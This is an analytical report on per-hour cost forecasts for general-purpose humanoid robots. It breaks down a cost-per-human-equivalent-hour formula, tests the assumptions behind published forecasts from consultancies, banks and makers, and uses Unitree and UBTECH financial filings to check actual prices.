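# How credible are per-hour cost projections for general-purpose humanoid robots?

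## What an hourly robot cost measures

A humanoid robot has two arms and a roughly human-sized body, usually on legs, and is intended for workplaces laid out for people. The industrial type stands 165 to 180 centimetres tall and weighs 65 to 80 kilograms, according to *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a market study from the Munich consultancy Roland Berger. "General-purpose" means that the robot can switch between many tasks without anyone re-engineering it for each one, which is currently more an aim than a description. Roland Berger expects the first humanoids to do well-defined jobs, mostly repetitive handling of materials, and acknowledges that in many of these the human shape offers little advantage over older kinds of automation. The commercial hope is that later robots will be able to load a machining centre during one shift and work in the logistics area during the next.

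The industry quotes costs by the hour because a general-purpose robot is meant to move between jobs. A factory can judge a conventional machine by its cost per part, because the machine makes one kind of part. A robot that does many jobs has no single product to measure its cost against, so sellers compare it with the hourly cost of the labour it would replace. The Robot Report quoted the chief executive of Agility Robotics, an American company whose robot Digit carries plastic totes in warehouses, as expecting payback in under two years "vs a human at a fully loaded $30 an hour".

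Forecasters make the same comparison but reach very different figures. RethinkX's *The disruption of labour by humanoid robots* predicts a cost of less than $10 an hour when the robots reach the market and less than ten cents before 2045. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) compares Roland Berger's $2 with JPMorgan's $10 to $12 and with reports of more than $35 from early industrial deployments. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about technology, but much of it arises because the forecasters divide different costs by different hours.

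### The formula

A buyer who wants to know whether a robot is cheaper than a person needs the cost of the robot's work per hour of human work that it replaces. This is the cost per human-equivalent hour:

cost per human-equivalent hour = (A + M + S + E) / (H × a × q)

An hourly robot cost is one year's spending on one robot divided by the number of hours a trained person would have needed to do the work the robot did that year.

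A is the price of the robot plus its installation, divided by its service life in years. M is yearly maintenance, repair and software fees. S is the yearly cost of the people who supervise the robot, remotely or on site. E is the cost of electricity, which is small. The robotics newsletter General Robots estimates a humanoid's power draw at very roughly 500 watts, which costs seven or eight cents an hour at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

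Scheduled hours, H, are the hours per year when the site has work for the robot, about 2,000 for one shift and about 4,000 for two. Availability, a, is the share of those hours in which the robot is working rather than charging, broken or waiting for help. Relative output, q, is the acceptable work the robot does in an hour of operation, divided by what a trained person does in an hour. A tote put on the wrong shelf doesn't count as acceptable work because someone else has to correct it.

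Minevich gives a small example that shows the effect of H. A $90,000 robot that lasts five years costs $18,000 a year. At 2,000 hours a year the hardware adds $9 to each hour. At 1,000 hours it adds $18, although the buyer has paid the same price for the same machine. (This is a plain division that leaves out interest. A buyer who borrowed the $90,000 at 8% would pay about $22,500 a year, or a little over $11 an hour on the fuller schedule.)

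Around 2024, a roboticist who had spent eight years on general-purpose robots at Google X estimated the hourly cost of a humanoid in General Robots. He assumed a $60,000 robot that lasts three years, so A is $20,000. M is $4,000, which covers two repairs a year, each with shipping, a technician's time and a week of lost work. S is $2,000, which covers a share of one remote operator, who earns $50,000 a year and looks after 50 robots, and a share of an on-site specialist, who spends a tenth of their time on a group of 20. The robot works one eight-hour shift six days a week, or 2,496 hours a year. The annual total of $26,000 therefore comes to $10.42 an hour, about a third of the $30 he took as the full hourly cost of a warehouse worker.

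He then took off 15% of the hours because a person who runs out of orders to pick can tape boxes or count stock, while a robot not trained for those jobs stands idle. He also assumed that the robot would need three hours to do what a person does in one. In the formula, H falls to about 2,120 and q is one third. The value of a stays at 1 because M already includes the cost of the lost weeks. The robot then costs almost $37 per human-equivalent hour, which is more than the person costs.

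The speeds in that model are out of date, but its structure still shows why the terms in the denominator deserve more attention than they usually get. Halving the price of his robot to $30,000 would lower the cost from $37 to about $23, because repair and supervision costs would not change. Doubling q would lower it to about $18, because the same total cost would then cover twice as much work. General Robots accordingly called the productivity ratio the biggest lever a humanoid company has. Minevich puts more weight on the schedule, arguing that software will raise output per hour but only the customer's site can supply the hours. Both terms are in the denominator, so doubling either would lower the cost equally, and the disagreement is over which is harder to increase.

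The terms are not independent. General Robots warns that a humanoid working two shifts must do some of its charging during working hours, will probably last fewer years and will need servicing more often. A larger H therefore tends to lower a and raise both A and M. Suppose the $90,000 robot wears out after 10,000 hours of operation, whatever its age. Running it for two shifts then wears it out in two and a half years, and the hardware still costs $9 an hour. The halving in Minevich's example holds only if age, not wear, ends the robot's life.

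### Four figures with one name

People use "cost per hour" for at least four quantities. The table shows each of them for the $90,000 robot at 2,000 hours a year. Minevich suggests that maintenance and other expenses might raise the robot's cost from $9 to about $12 an hour, which implies about $6,000 a year on top of the hardware. The table also assumes 80% availability, which is purely illustrative, and half a worker's output. The output figure follows JPMorgan's estimate, as Minevich reports it, that matching one worker currently takes about two humanoids.

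| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost without the machine | $6,000 / 2,000 | $3 |
| Cost per powered hour | $24,000 / 2,000 | $12 |
| Cost per productive hour | $24,000 / (2,000 × 0.8) | $15 |
| Cost per human-equivalent hour | $24,000 / (2,000 × 0.8 × 0.5) | $30 |

The results differ by a factor of ten for the same robot. The last line assumes that JPMorgan's two-to-one ratio excludes downtime. If the ratio instead compares whole shifts, it already accounts for the 80%, and the result is $24.

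Running cost without the machine is the easiest of these to mistake for a wage. Roland Berger's $2 is one such figure. The study calls it an "hourly operating rate" and compares it directly with human labour costs. According to Minevich, it covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, but not the purchase or lease of the robot. Roland Berger's *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026), the press release for the study, makes the wage comparison in its title and uses the phrase "running costs" in its text. The consultancy's own optimistic projection is that an advanced humanoid will cost $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035. Spread over five years of single shifts, that price adds $2 to $3 an hour, which at least doubles the $2 figure even without the cost of supervision or an allowance for slow robots.

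Cost per powered hour includes the cost of the machine and is averaged over every hour the robot is switched on, whether or not it is working. In RethinkX's illustration, a lifetime cost of $200,000 over 20,000 hours comes to $10 an hour, which the think tank then treats as the price of the robot's labour. That is valid only if the robot works the whole time and keeps pace with a person. If it does half as much as a person would in those hours, the same robot costs $20 for each hour's worth of human work.

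Cost per productive hour counts only the hours a robot is working, not its idle time. Minevich defines it as the purchase or lease cost divided by the productive hours of the robot's life, plus power, maintenance, software, integration and supervision. This is a sound way to compare robots on the same task, but it is not enough to compare a robot with a worker, because a robot can be busy for an hour and get very little done.

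*人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes robots from the Chinese maker Robotera that began work in a real logistics centre at around 100 items an hour. After half a year of tuning they reached 1,200, the pace of a skilled worker, so their output relative to a human's rose from about one twelfth to one. At $15 per productive hour, such a robot would cost $180 per human-equivalent hour at the start and $15 at the end, but a log of its operating hours would not show the difference. Huxiu adds that the accounts so far leave out the engineers' time during those six months. In the formula, that time belongs in A, as part of installation.

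### Whose cost goes into the formula

The numerator can be wrong in a similar way, because "what a robot costs" can mean the cost to the company that makes it or any of several costs to the company that uses it.

A robot's cost to its maker includes parts (the bill of materials), assembly, testing, rejected units, shipping, overhead and development. The selling price has to cover all of this and leave a profit. Roland Berger projects that in 2035 the parts of an advanced humanoid will cost $11,000 and the robot will sell for $20,000 to $30,000, so parts would make up roughly 37% to 55% of the price. An hourly figure based only on parts therefore omits about half of what the buyer will pay for the machine.

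The customer's total is larger still, because it includes installation, software, upkeep and staff. Agility offers Digit at a purchase price of about $200,000, with a five-year bill of about $400,000 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). It also offers robots-as-a-service, a contract in which the customer pays a regular fee and the maker owns and maintains the robot. The fee replaces the purchase price and M, but the customer still pays for supervision and may pay separately for installation.

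Prices in a young market can also be below cost. Roland Berger advises factories and warehouses to offer robot makers their sites as training grounds in return for preferential prices. Because these customers supply data as well as money, an hourly cost based on their discounted price is accurate for them but is weak evidence of what later customers will pay.

### The worker's side of the comparison

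The right comparison for a robot's hourly cost is the fully loaded cost of an hour of labour, not the wage alone. An employer who no longer needs an hour of somebody's work saves the wage plus payroll taxes, benefits and the other costs of employing that person.

Labour in US warehousing and storage cost employers about $36.33 an hour in 2025. This estimate divides the industry's total labour cost of $132.2 billion (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor Compensation for Transportation and Warehousing*, 2026) by its 3.64 billion hours worked (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Hours Worked for Transportation and Warehousing*, 2026). Average hourly earnings in the industry, which exclude most benefits and the employer's payroll taxes, were a preliminary $26.97 in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage*. Comparing a robot with earnings alone would therefore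 understate the possible saving by around $9 an hour.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), shows where the difference comes from. In March 2026, private employers spent $35.81 per hour worked on people in transportation and material moving, a group that includes drivers as well as warehouse workers. Wages made up $24.66 of this. Insurance, mostly for health, added $3.38, legally required contributions such as Social Security $2.97, paid leave $2.09, retirement plans $1.42, and overtime premiums and bonuses $1.29. Because the total includes the cost of paid leave but is divided only by hours worked, it measures the cost of an hour on the job, which makes it a fair comparison for the cost of an hour of robot work.

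The warehouse average of $36 still makes the robot look somewhat better by comparison than it should, because it includes managers, whose median wage is nearly $48. For people who move freight and stock by hand, the job humanoids are closest to doing, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a 2025 median wage of $22.06. If benefits add 45% to that wage, as they do for the wider occupational group, the full cost is about $32 an hour. Agility's benchmark of $30 is therefore reasonable and slightly conservative.

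Other benchmarks can mislead. The same survey gives $49.04 for the whole transportation and warehousing industry, which includes airlines and railways. General Robots mentions more than $70 an hour for an office cleaner in Silicon Valley, but that includes the salaries of the cleaner's supervisors and the contractor's profit, and a fair comparison would add the robot's share of both to its cost. Retailers pay only $24.64 for an hour of transportation and material moving work. At $30 per human-equivalent hour, the $90,000 robot in the table would save a typical warehouse a couple of dollars an hour but cost a retailer over $5 an hour more than a human worker.

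## The published forecasts and their assumptions

Forecasters rarely publish the whole calculation behind an hourly cost estimate. Most give the result and one or two inputs, such as the robot's price but not its service life. Readers can often work backwards to the missing input and judge whether it is believable.

The lowest figures come from the think tank RethinkX. Its *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) predicts that robot labour will enter the market at well under $10 an hour, then fall below $1 before 2035 and below ten cents before 2045. In support, it cites a calculation by RethinkX's research director, Adam Dorr, whose *The Painful Truth about AI & Robotics* puts the work of a $10,000 robot at 25 cents an hour.

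Roland Berger's $2 comes next, followed by a group of figures around $5. Strategy&, PwC's strategy consultancy, gives one in its 2024 paper *The future is now for humanoid robotics*. Morgan Stanley used the same number in a 2025 note on Tesla, according to OODA Loop's *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans*. The market-research firm IDTechEx, in *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, But Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output* (2026), expects less than $5 by about 2030 at busy industrial sites. The investment bank William Blair expects less than $10 by the early 2030s. JPMorgan's estimate, as Minevich reports it, is $10 to $12.

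Robot makers mostly announce price targets and leave others to estimate the hourly cost. Tesla is aiming for a price of $20,000 to $30,000 for its Optimus robot, according to RethinkX. Brett Adcock, who runs the American maker Figure, expects humanoids to cost as little as laptops within a decade, Business Today (2025) reported. Agility, however, has published a cost model in the filing for its planned stock-market merger. Minevich divides that model's five-year total by the hours worked and gets about $40 an hour for one shift and $20 for two.

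In the table, A stands for the robot and its installation, M for maintenance and software, and E for electricity.

| Forecast | Cost per hour | Target date | Assumed price | Assumed life and hours | Costs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RethinkX, 2026 | Under $10; under $1; under 10 cents | Market entry; before 2035; before 2045 | $200,000 lifetime cost, for the $10 only | 20,000 hours, for the $10 only | Lifetime cost, not itemised |
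| Dorr | 25 cents | None | $10,000 | 5 years at 8,030 hours | A |
| Roland Berger, 2026 | About $2 | 2035, the date of its price range | $20,000–30,000 | Not given | M and E, according to Minevich |
| Strategy&, 2024 | $5 | None | Not given | 3 years at up to 7,000 hours | "Ownership cost", not itemised |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025, via OODA Loop | $5 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
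| IDTechEx, 2026 | Under $5 | About 2030 | $37,000 | "High utilisation", no number | A; others not given |
| William Blair, 2026 | Under $10 | Early 2030s | $20,000–30,000 | Not given | Not given |
| JPMorgan, via Minevich | $10–12 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Agility, 2026, via Minevich | $20–40 | Its next robot | $400,000 five-year total | 5 years at 2,000–4,000 hours | Five-year total |

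RethinkX, Roland Berger, Strategy& and IDTechEx give no figure for supervision alongside their hourly costs.

### The 25-cent robot

Dorr divides the robot's lifetime cost by the hours it works:

$10,000 / (22 hours × 365 days × 5 years) = $10,000 / 40,150 hours ≈ 25 cents an hour

In the formula for cost per human-equivalent hour, this means A is $2,000 a year and H is 8,030 hours. Maintenance, supervision and electricity costs are zero, and availability and relative output are one. These values assume that the robot never needs repairs or supervision, has work to do 22 hours a day, including holidays, and does every task as fast as a trained person.

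When RethinkX repeats the calculation, it notes that electricity and maintenance are extra, so "lifetime cost" covers only the purchase. Dorr also calls the 25 cents a marginal cost, which in economics means the cost of one more hour. An extra hour of use doesn't change the purchase price, so 25 cents is the average hourly cost of buying the machine.

Dorr's figure of 25 cents an hour leaves out electricity and supervision, which are small compared with a wage but large compared with 25 cents. Electricity adds seven or eight cents an hour, and even the very light supervision in the General Robots model adds 80 cents. A longer schedule doesn't lower the hourly cost of supervision, because someone must be on call whenever the robot is running. With electricity and supervision included, Dorr's robot costs more than $1.10 an hour.

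The hourly cost also depends on how many hours the robot works each year. The same $10,000 robot costs 50 cents an hour on two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year, and $1 an hour on one shift. If the one-shift robot also works at half a person's pace, it costs $2 to do what a person does in an hour. That is eight times Dorr's figure, assuming the same price and service life and still no repair costs.

Batteries also limit the schedule. Roland Berger puts current running time at two to eight hours per charge. With a 45-minute fast charge, an eight-hour battery would allow almost 22 hours of work a day and a two-hour battery between 17 and 18, though the consultancy warns that fast charging shortens battery life. There is also very little experience of running humanoid robots for anything close to 40,150 hours. When Minevich wrote in October 2026, Agility's entire fleet had logged a little over 65,000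 hours at customer sites, less than the combined lifetime hours Dorr assumes for two robots.

### RethinkX's wider case

RethinkX acknowledges in its 2026 article that early robots are less reliable and wear out sooner, that owners also pay for software, downtime and integration, and that shortages of rare-earth materials could interrupt the fall in costs. It maintains that "the direction and the magnitude are robust". The direction is hard to dispute, but including the factors missing from its projection would change the magnitude.

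RethinkX's *15 Insights into Humanoid Robotics* also proposes a better measure than dollars per hour, "tasks per hour per dollar", on the grounds that robots take over tasks and not whole jobs. If the dollars are the robot's hourly cost, this is the same as tasks per dollar, which accounts for the robot's speed. A warehouse worker who costs $36 an hour and moves 100 totes in that time moves 2.8 totes per dollar. A robot that costs $10 an hour and moves only 50 totes moves five per dollar, so it is cheaper despite being slower. But RethinkX states its three milestones in dollars per hour without giving a number of tasks, so nobody can check them by its own measure.

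A less generous example from the same think tank implies an hourly cost ten times Dorr's 25 cents. RethinkX's *Robotics ROI Calculator* lets users choose a robot's price, life and productivity relative to a person. The accompanying essay, *How much should we invest in humanoid robotics?*, assumes a robot that costs $20,000 over a four-year life and concludes that the United States could double its productive workforce for $840 billion a year. At $5,000 per robot per year, that money pays for 168 million robots, or about one for each American worker. If each robot does one person's work for the year, roughly 2,000 hours, the cost is $2.50 per human-equivalent hour. RethinkX describes the calculator as an illustration and not a rigorous analysis, but $2.50 is still much closer to the number a buyer needs.

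The 2045 figure depends mainly on the claim that robots will build robots, which RethinkX calls autocatalysis. Robots would work in robot factories, mines and energy projects. Cheaper labour there would make the next robots cheaper, and those would lower the cost of labour again. Suppose wages, traced back through every supplier, account for 60% of a $10,000 robot's cost, and robots take over all of this work for almost nothing. The robot's cost then falls to about $4,000, or ten cents an hour over 40,150 hours.

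The mechanism could in principle lower hardware costs to about the level RethinkX expects. It would weaken as the wage share shrank, because the owners of mines, land and patents would still want payment. It also can't start until robots are already good at factory work, so it does little to support the earlier milestones. At today's prices, electricity would make up three quarters of a ten-cent hourly cost, though RethinkX expects power to become cheaper too.

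The yearly declines in RethinkX's forecast are less extreme than its end point. To go from $10 in 2026 to $1 in 2035, the hourly cost would have to fall about 23% a year, and to reach ten cents in 2045 it would then have to fall about 21% a year. IDTechEx expects the average price of a humanoid to fall from $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 in 2030, or about 17% a year. At that rate, an hour of work that costs $10 in 2026 would cost about $1.80 in 2035 and 28 cents in 2045. RethinkX differs in expecting a slightly faster decline to continue for two decades and to apply to the full cost of the work, including repairs and supervision.

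### What Roland Berger's $2 covers

According to Minevich, Roland Berger's $2 "hourly operating rate" excludes the cost of buying the robot. The study shows no calculation for the rate, and the consultancy's web summary, *Humanoid robots* (2026), refers only to "projected operating costs". Readers could easily assume that the $2 covers the purchase, because Roland Berger introduces it immediately after a projected cost of $20,000 to $30,000 per robot, including training the robot.

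Either reading is arithmetically possible. Over five years of two-shift work, or 20,000 hours, the robot would cost $1 to $1.50 an hour to buy, leaving 50 cents to $1 an hour to run it. On one shift, the purchase alone would cost at least the full $2 an hour.

If the $2 covers only running costs, it amounts to $4,000 a year on one shift, the same sum that General Robots allowed for repairs. This looks reasonable given Roland Berger's own data. The consultancy reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use, and it expects the parts for a robot's hands to cost $1,400 in 2035. Replacing the hands once a year at parts cost, plus electricity, would come to about $1,550, leaving $2,450 for software, network access and other servicing.

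The word "operating" and these calculations both support Minevich's reading, although Minevich cites no source for it beyond the study. Minevich also makes the puzzling claim that $2 an hour beats American warehouse wages only if the robot runs 60% to 70% of the time. A robot that cost $2 per scheduled hour and worked a tenth of the time would cost $20 per working hour, still less than the $27 average wage. The 60% to 70% threshold must therefore reflect costs beyond the $2, perhaps including the robot's purchase price.

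If Roland Berger's $2 an hour excludes the purchase price, a buyer in 2035 would pay $3 to $3.50 an hour to run the robot on two shifts, before supervision and assuming it works as fast as a person. Roland Berger uses the $2 figure to argue that labour-intensive production could become viable again in high-wage regions. That argument would still hold at $3.50, because the robot would be far cheaper than a European factory worker, but it depends much more on the assumption about speed.

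### Working backwards from $5 and $10

Strategy& assumes a three-year life, which it calls conservative, and says that humanoids can work up to 20 hours a day for more than 350 days a year, or about 21,000 hours in total. The paper doesn't state the price behind its figure of $5 an hour, but it mentions Tesla's target of $20,000, which over 21,000 hours comes to 95 cents an hour. At $5 an hour, the robot's lifetime cost would be $105,000. Strategy& may instead have used the hours of a human employee, which it gives as 240 eight-hour days a year, in which case $5 an hour implies a lifetime cost of about $29,000.

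Strategy& also treats the longer schedule as "around four times the labor productivity of humans". A robot that works nearly four times as many hours as a person, at the same pace, produces nearly four times as much in a year, but its output per hour is the same. At half the pace, it would produce less than twice as much in a year.

IDTechEx's "operating cost" is broader than Roland Berger's because it includes the robot's purchase price, spread over its working hours. A $37,000 robot working two shifts a day for five years costs $1.85 an hour in hardware, which leaves about $3 an hour for everything else if the total is to stay below $5. That total therefore needs no unusual assumptions about the schedule, provided that the price forecast is right and supervision is light. IDTechEx also cautions that an hour of robot work is not directly equivalent to an hour of human work.

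IDTechEx is more optimistic about the present, calculating that in 2026 a humanoid can pay for itself in around six months on a high-utilisation site and about 15 months on a medium one. If prices fall at a steady rate between its 2024 and 2030 figures, a robot costs about $79,000 in 2026. That would pay for about 2,200 hours of human work in a US warehouse, where labour costs $36 an hour. To replace those hours in six months, the robot would have to work 12 hours a day, every day, at a trained person's pace, with no maintenance or supervision costs. It would need to replace fewer hours in car factories, where IDTechEx expects most of the early demand, because labour there usually costs more. The 15-month estimate is easier to believe because a single ordinary shift provides more than enough hours. But Robotera's logistics robots needed half a year of tuning to reach a skilled worker's speed.

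According to OODA Loop, Morgan Stanley estimates that a robot costing $5 an hour could match two workers who earn $25 an hour each, creating about $200,000 of value over its working life. At a saving of $45 an hour, the robot would reach $200,000 in only about 4,400 hours, or a little over two years of single shifts. The bank may have discounted future savings heavily or assumed a short working life.

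It is also unclear why one robot would do the work of two people. If it works twice as fast, the cost per human-equivalent hour is $2.50. If it works two shifts, the cost per human-equivalent hour is still $5, because the second shift adds cost as well as output.

JPMorgan's figure of $10 to $12 per hour is close to the hourly cost of the $90,000 robot in Minevich's example, although the commentary doesn't present the example as JPMorgan's calculation. If it takes two humanoids to do the work of one person, as the bank estimates, the cost is $20 to $24 per human-equivalent hour.

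William Blair's figure seems to have started as a forecast of the cost of training data. On its web page, the bank projects robot operating costs below $10 an hour by the early 2030s and refers readers to a research report by its analysts, *Race to Infinite Labor* (Sparenblek, Dorsheimer and colleagues, 2026). The report contains no hourly cost for a robot's work, but it does forecast that an hour of training data, mostly recordings of people guiding robots through tasks, will cost less than $10 by then. An hour of good data cost about $340 to produce in early 2024 and $118 in early 2026. If the decline continues at the same rate, the cost will drop below $10 in late 2030, which fits the date on the web page.

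The web page also turns the analysts' $100,000 for parts into a "$100,000 price tag". The forecast could still be correct. Sparenblek and colleagues want to see robots last five to eight years and need no more than 5% to 10% of their cost in yearly maintenance. A $30,000 robot that lasted five years and needed 10% a year in maintenance would cost $4.50 an hour on one shift, before supervision. But William Blair has not published a calculation that leads to $10, so the figure does not support the other forecasts.

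### How much of the spread is real disagreement

IDTechEx's figure of $5 an hour is twenty times Dorr's 25 cents. Spreading each forecaster's robot price over the same 20,000 hours removes most of the gap. The hardware then costs 50 cents an hour for RethinkX's $10,000 robot, $1 to $1.50 for Roland Berger's and $1.85 for IDTechEx's, so the highest figure is less than four times the lowest.

Part of the remaining difference arises because the prices are for different years. IDTechEx's price is for 2030, while RethinkX's $10,000 matches its estimate in *15 Insights into Humanoid Robotics* that a million robots might cost $10 billion by 2035. Roland Berger expects a 2035 price two to three times as high as RethinkX's. IDTechEx's price is in line with Bank of America's forecast, reported by Fortune (2026), that the parts of a Chinese-made humanoid will cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Parts make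 up 37% to 55% of the price in Roland Berger's projection. If the same is true of the Chinese-made robot, it would sell for up to $31,000 at the 55% share or up to $46,000 at the 37% share.

The forecasters disagree more about how long the robots will work than about hardware prices, which are closer together than the headlines suggest. Dorr assumes 40,150 hours, nearly twice the life in Strategy&'s paper and about twice the 20,000 hours that RethinkX itself uses to illustrate its $10 figure. At Dorr's price, a robot that wears out after 20,000 hours costs 50 cents an hour, however many hours a day it runs.

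Running costs are another real difference between the forecasts, though the headlines obscure it. RethinkX expects an hour of robot labour to cost less than $1 in total before 2035. If Minevich is right about the figure, Roland Berger expects energy, software, network and maintenance alone to cost $2 an hour in 2035. A cheaper robot wouldn't close this gap, because the $2 doesn't include the cost of buying the robot.

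The forecasts may differ most on output. Morgan Stanley assumes one robot does the work of two people, while JPMorgan assumes it currently takes two robots to do the work of one person, a fourfold difference. Timing may explain part of this, since JPMorgan is describing today's robots and Morgan Stanley one that costs $5 an hour. But combining Morgan Stanley's $5 with JPMorgan's output assumption gives $10 per human-equivalent hour, compared with $2.50 using Morgan Stanley's own.

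### What the forecasters sell

Roland Berger advises companies such as robot makers, parts suppliers and factory operators, and its study recommends that such companies move early into humanoids. In its paper, Strategy& urges the Gulf states to invest. IDTechEx's article promotes the market report that contains its full forecasts. RethinkX sells no robots but campaigns for public funding for them, arguing in *15 Insights into Humanoid Robotics* that "national mobilization and enormous investments" are already justified.

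William Blair discloses that it trades shares of Tesla, Nvidia and other companies with a stake in robotics, and that it expects or intends to seek investment-banking fees from them within three months. Even so, its analysts Sparenblek and colleagues rate Tesla neutral, list its missed deadlines and point out that it has released no robust data on breakdowns or service costs.

Sceptical estimates can have commercial connections too. The General Robots calculation is easy to follow, but it also appears, under the title *Humanoid Robots*, on the website of the robot maker Robust.AI.

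Commercial interest does not reliably predict which forecasts are lowest. Agility, the only company in the table that sells humanoids, has published the highest hourly cost. Its figure appeared in a securities filing, where misleading investors carries legal risk, and was for a robot it intends to deliver soon, whereas RethinkX's was for a robot that nobody has built.

### Earlier forecasts that can now be checked

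For its first milestone, market entry, RethinkX predicted a cost of under $10 an hour. Humanoids are now on the market, and RethinkX's 2026 article puts current rental rates at "roughly $10 to $30 an hour". It also mentions a home robot, 1X's NEO, at $499 a month, which comes to $3 an hour if the robot works a full single shift. Whether the prediction has come true depends on how much useful work a NEO does in that time. RethinkX also thought it unlikely that a humanoid would cost more than an inexpensive car, even at the start of commercial deployment. The Unitree G1, at around $16,000, is consistent with that expectation, but Agility's warehouse robot Digit costs about $200,000, far more than an inexpensive car.

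Tesla has a poor record of meeting its production plans for Optimus. Sparenblek and colleagues report that it planned to build about 10,000 of the robots in 2025 but did not. It then cancelled an April 2026 event for the third version and put off the production ramp-up until the end of the year. These delays affect the cost forecast because Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised a cost below $20,000 only once production exceeds a million robots a year.

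Goldman Sachs offers the clearest test of a cost forecast, but later accounts misstate it. It estimated that the cost of parts for a high-specification humanoid fell by about 40%, from $250,000 to $150,000, between 2022 and 2023. Strategy& reports the two figures as prices rather than the cost of parts. RethinkX dates the 40% fall to 2025 and adds that analysts had expected only 15% to 20%.

On those numbers, the analysts were too cautious, at least for one year. But Goldman Sachs attributes the fall mainly to replacing the top-performance parts that laboratories had been using with cheaper ones from a wider choice of Chinese suppliers. A company can make that switch only once for each part. Estimates for 2026 suggest that the 40% rate did not last, at least outside China. Sparenblek and colleagues put average parts costs at roughly $100,000, and Fortune puts the cost of producing a Western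 pilot robot at $90,000 to $100,000. Compared with $150,000 in 2023, that is a fall of about 13% to 16% a year, close to the bottom of the range that analysts had expected.

Chinese costs have probably fallen faster, though the evidence is hard to compare. Bank of America estimates that the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025, but that robot may be simpler than the one Goldman Sachs considered. RethinkX cites a leading manufacturer whose average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. An average also falls when a company starts selling smaller models, even if the price of its full-sized robot stays the same.

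## What humanoid robots cost to build and buy today

The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, fell from about $85,000 to $25,000 in two years. To join the Shanghai stock exchange in August 2026, Unitree had to publish how many humanoids it had sold, for how much, and what they had cost to make. UBTECH, a Shenzhen company listed in Hong Kong, publishes its humanoid revenue and how many robots it sold. These accounts are better evidence than list prices, which often apply to a basic version that few customers buy.

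### What customers paid

Unitree sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025 for ¥867.8 million, according to its share prospectus (2026). That is an average of ¥166,400 each, or about $24,700. All conversions from yuan here use 6.74 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026). Some users paid more than the average suggests, because 38% of Unitree's sales go through distributors, who add their own margin.

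UBTECH earned ¥590.3 million from full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). KrASIA reports that UBTECH sold 921 of them, which works out to an average of about ¥641,000 ($95,000) each, nearly four times Unitree's average.

Size explains part of the difference. UBTECH counts only robots taller than 160 centimetres as full-size, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). Unitree's best-selling humanoid, the G1, is medium-sized.

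The two figures also cover different things. UBTECH's revenue is for "products and services", so it includes work such as adapting robots to a customer's site, and 96% of it came from robots and services tailored to particular sectors. Unitree mostly sells standard machines that customers program themselves. In the hourly cost formula, a Unitree buyer would still have to add installation to A, while a UBTECH buyer has probably already paid for some of it.

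UBTECH's average revenue per full-size humanoid is falling too. The company earned ¥820.6 million from these robots in 2025, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, and the Shenzhen commission reports sales of 1,079 robots. That is about ¥760,500 each, or $113,000, so the average dropped by 16% in the following half-year. In June 2026, UBTECH (2026) launched the U1 series of lifelike companion robots, which starts at ¥119,800, or $17,800, and reported more than 13,000 orders. If the company counts these as full-size humanoids, the average may soon drop much further for a reason unrelated to factory robots.

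Revenue also includes money that customers may never pay. Across its whole business, UBTECH booked ¥91 million of credit losses for expected non-payment in the first half of 2026, up from ¥1.3 million a year earlier.

Huxiu reported that research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and industrial uses only 9%. Most of Unitree's customers were therefore not buying labour. A university laboratory wants a robot it can reprogram and experiment on, and does not need it to work 2,000 hours a year.

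Industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70% of the roughly 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from about half of shipments a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). But "commercial" is a broad category. UBTECH uses the word for robots that greet visitors, guide them round exhibitions and perform. It recorded no revenue from full-size humanoids for logistics customers in that half-year, although its sector-tailored sales include factory robots.

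### How much of Unitree's price fall was cheaper production

eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* presents the drop from $85,000 to $25,000 as a sign of how quickly Unitree is cutting its costs, which the company attributes to making its own core components. The prospectus gives the cost of the humanoids sold each year, so it is possible to check. The averages below come from dividing revenue and cost by the number of robots.

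| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price | Average production cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | $88,000 | $10,900 | 88% |
| 2024 | 412 | $38,600 | $11,900 | 69% |
| 2025 | 5,215 | $24,700 | $9,100 | 63% |

Between 2023 and 2025, the average price of Unitree's humanoid robots fell by 72%, or about ¥427,000, while the average production cost fell by only 16%, or about ¥12,000. Lower production costs therefore account for roughly 3% of the price drop, and lower gross profit per robot accounts for the rest.

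The starting point is also weak, because it is based on only five robots. Unitree says this batch of its full-size H1 is not comparable with later sales, because commercial humanoids were scarce at the time and it could charge a high price.

Comparing 2024 with 2025 avoids that problem. Between those years, the price fell by 36% and the production cost by 23%. At an online investor event, Unitree's finance chief, Wang Feng, attributed the lower costs to savings in production and purchasing (Zheng, 2026, *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*). But the G1, which went on sale in 2024, costs less to make than the H1, so some of the 23% drop reflects the G1's smaller size. Unitree also cut its prices in 2025 as more competitors entered the market.

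eWeek adds that Unitree's profit margin improved to nearly 60% even as prices fell. That is the margin on everything the company sells. The margin on humanoids went down, as the table shows, but the margin on Unitree's four-legged robots went up. Humanoids, which still have the higher margin of the two, also grew from 2% of the company's main sales to 52%.

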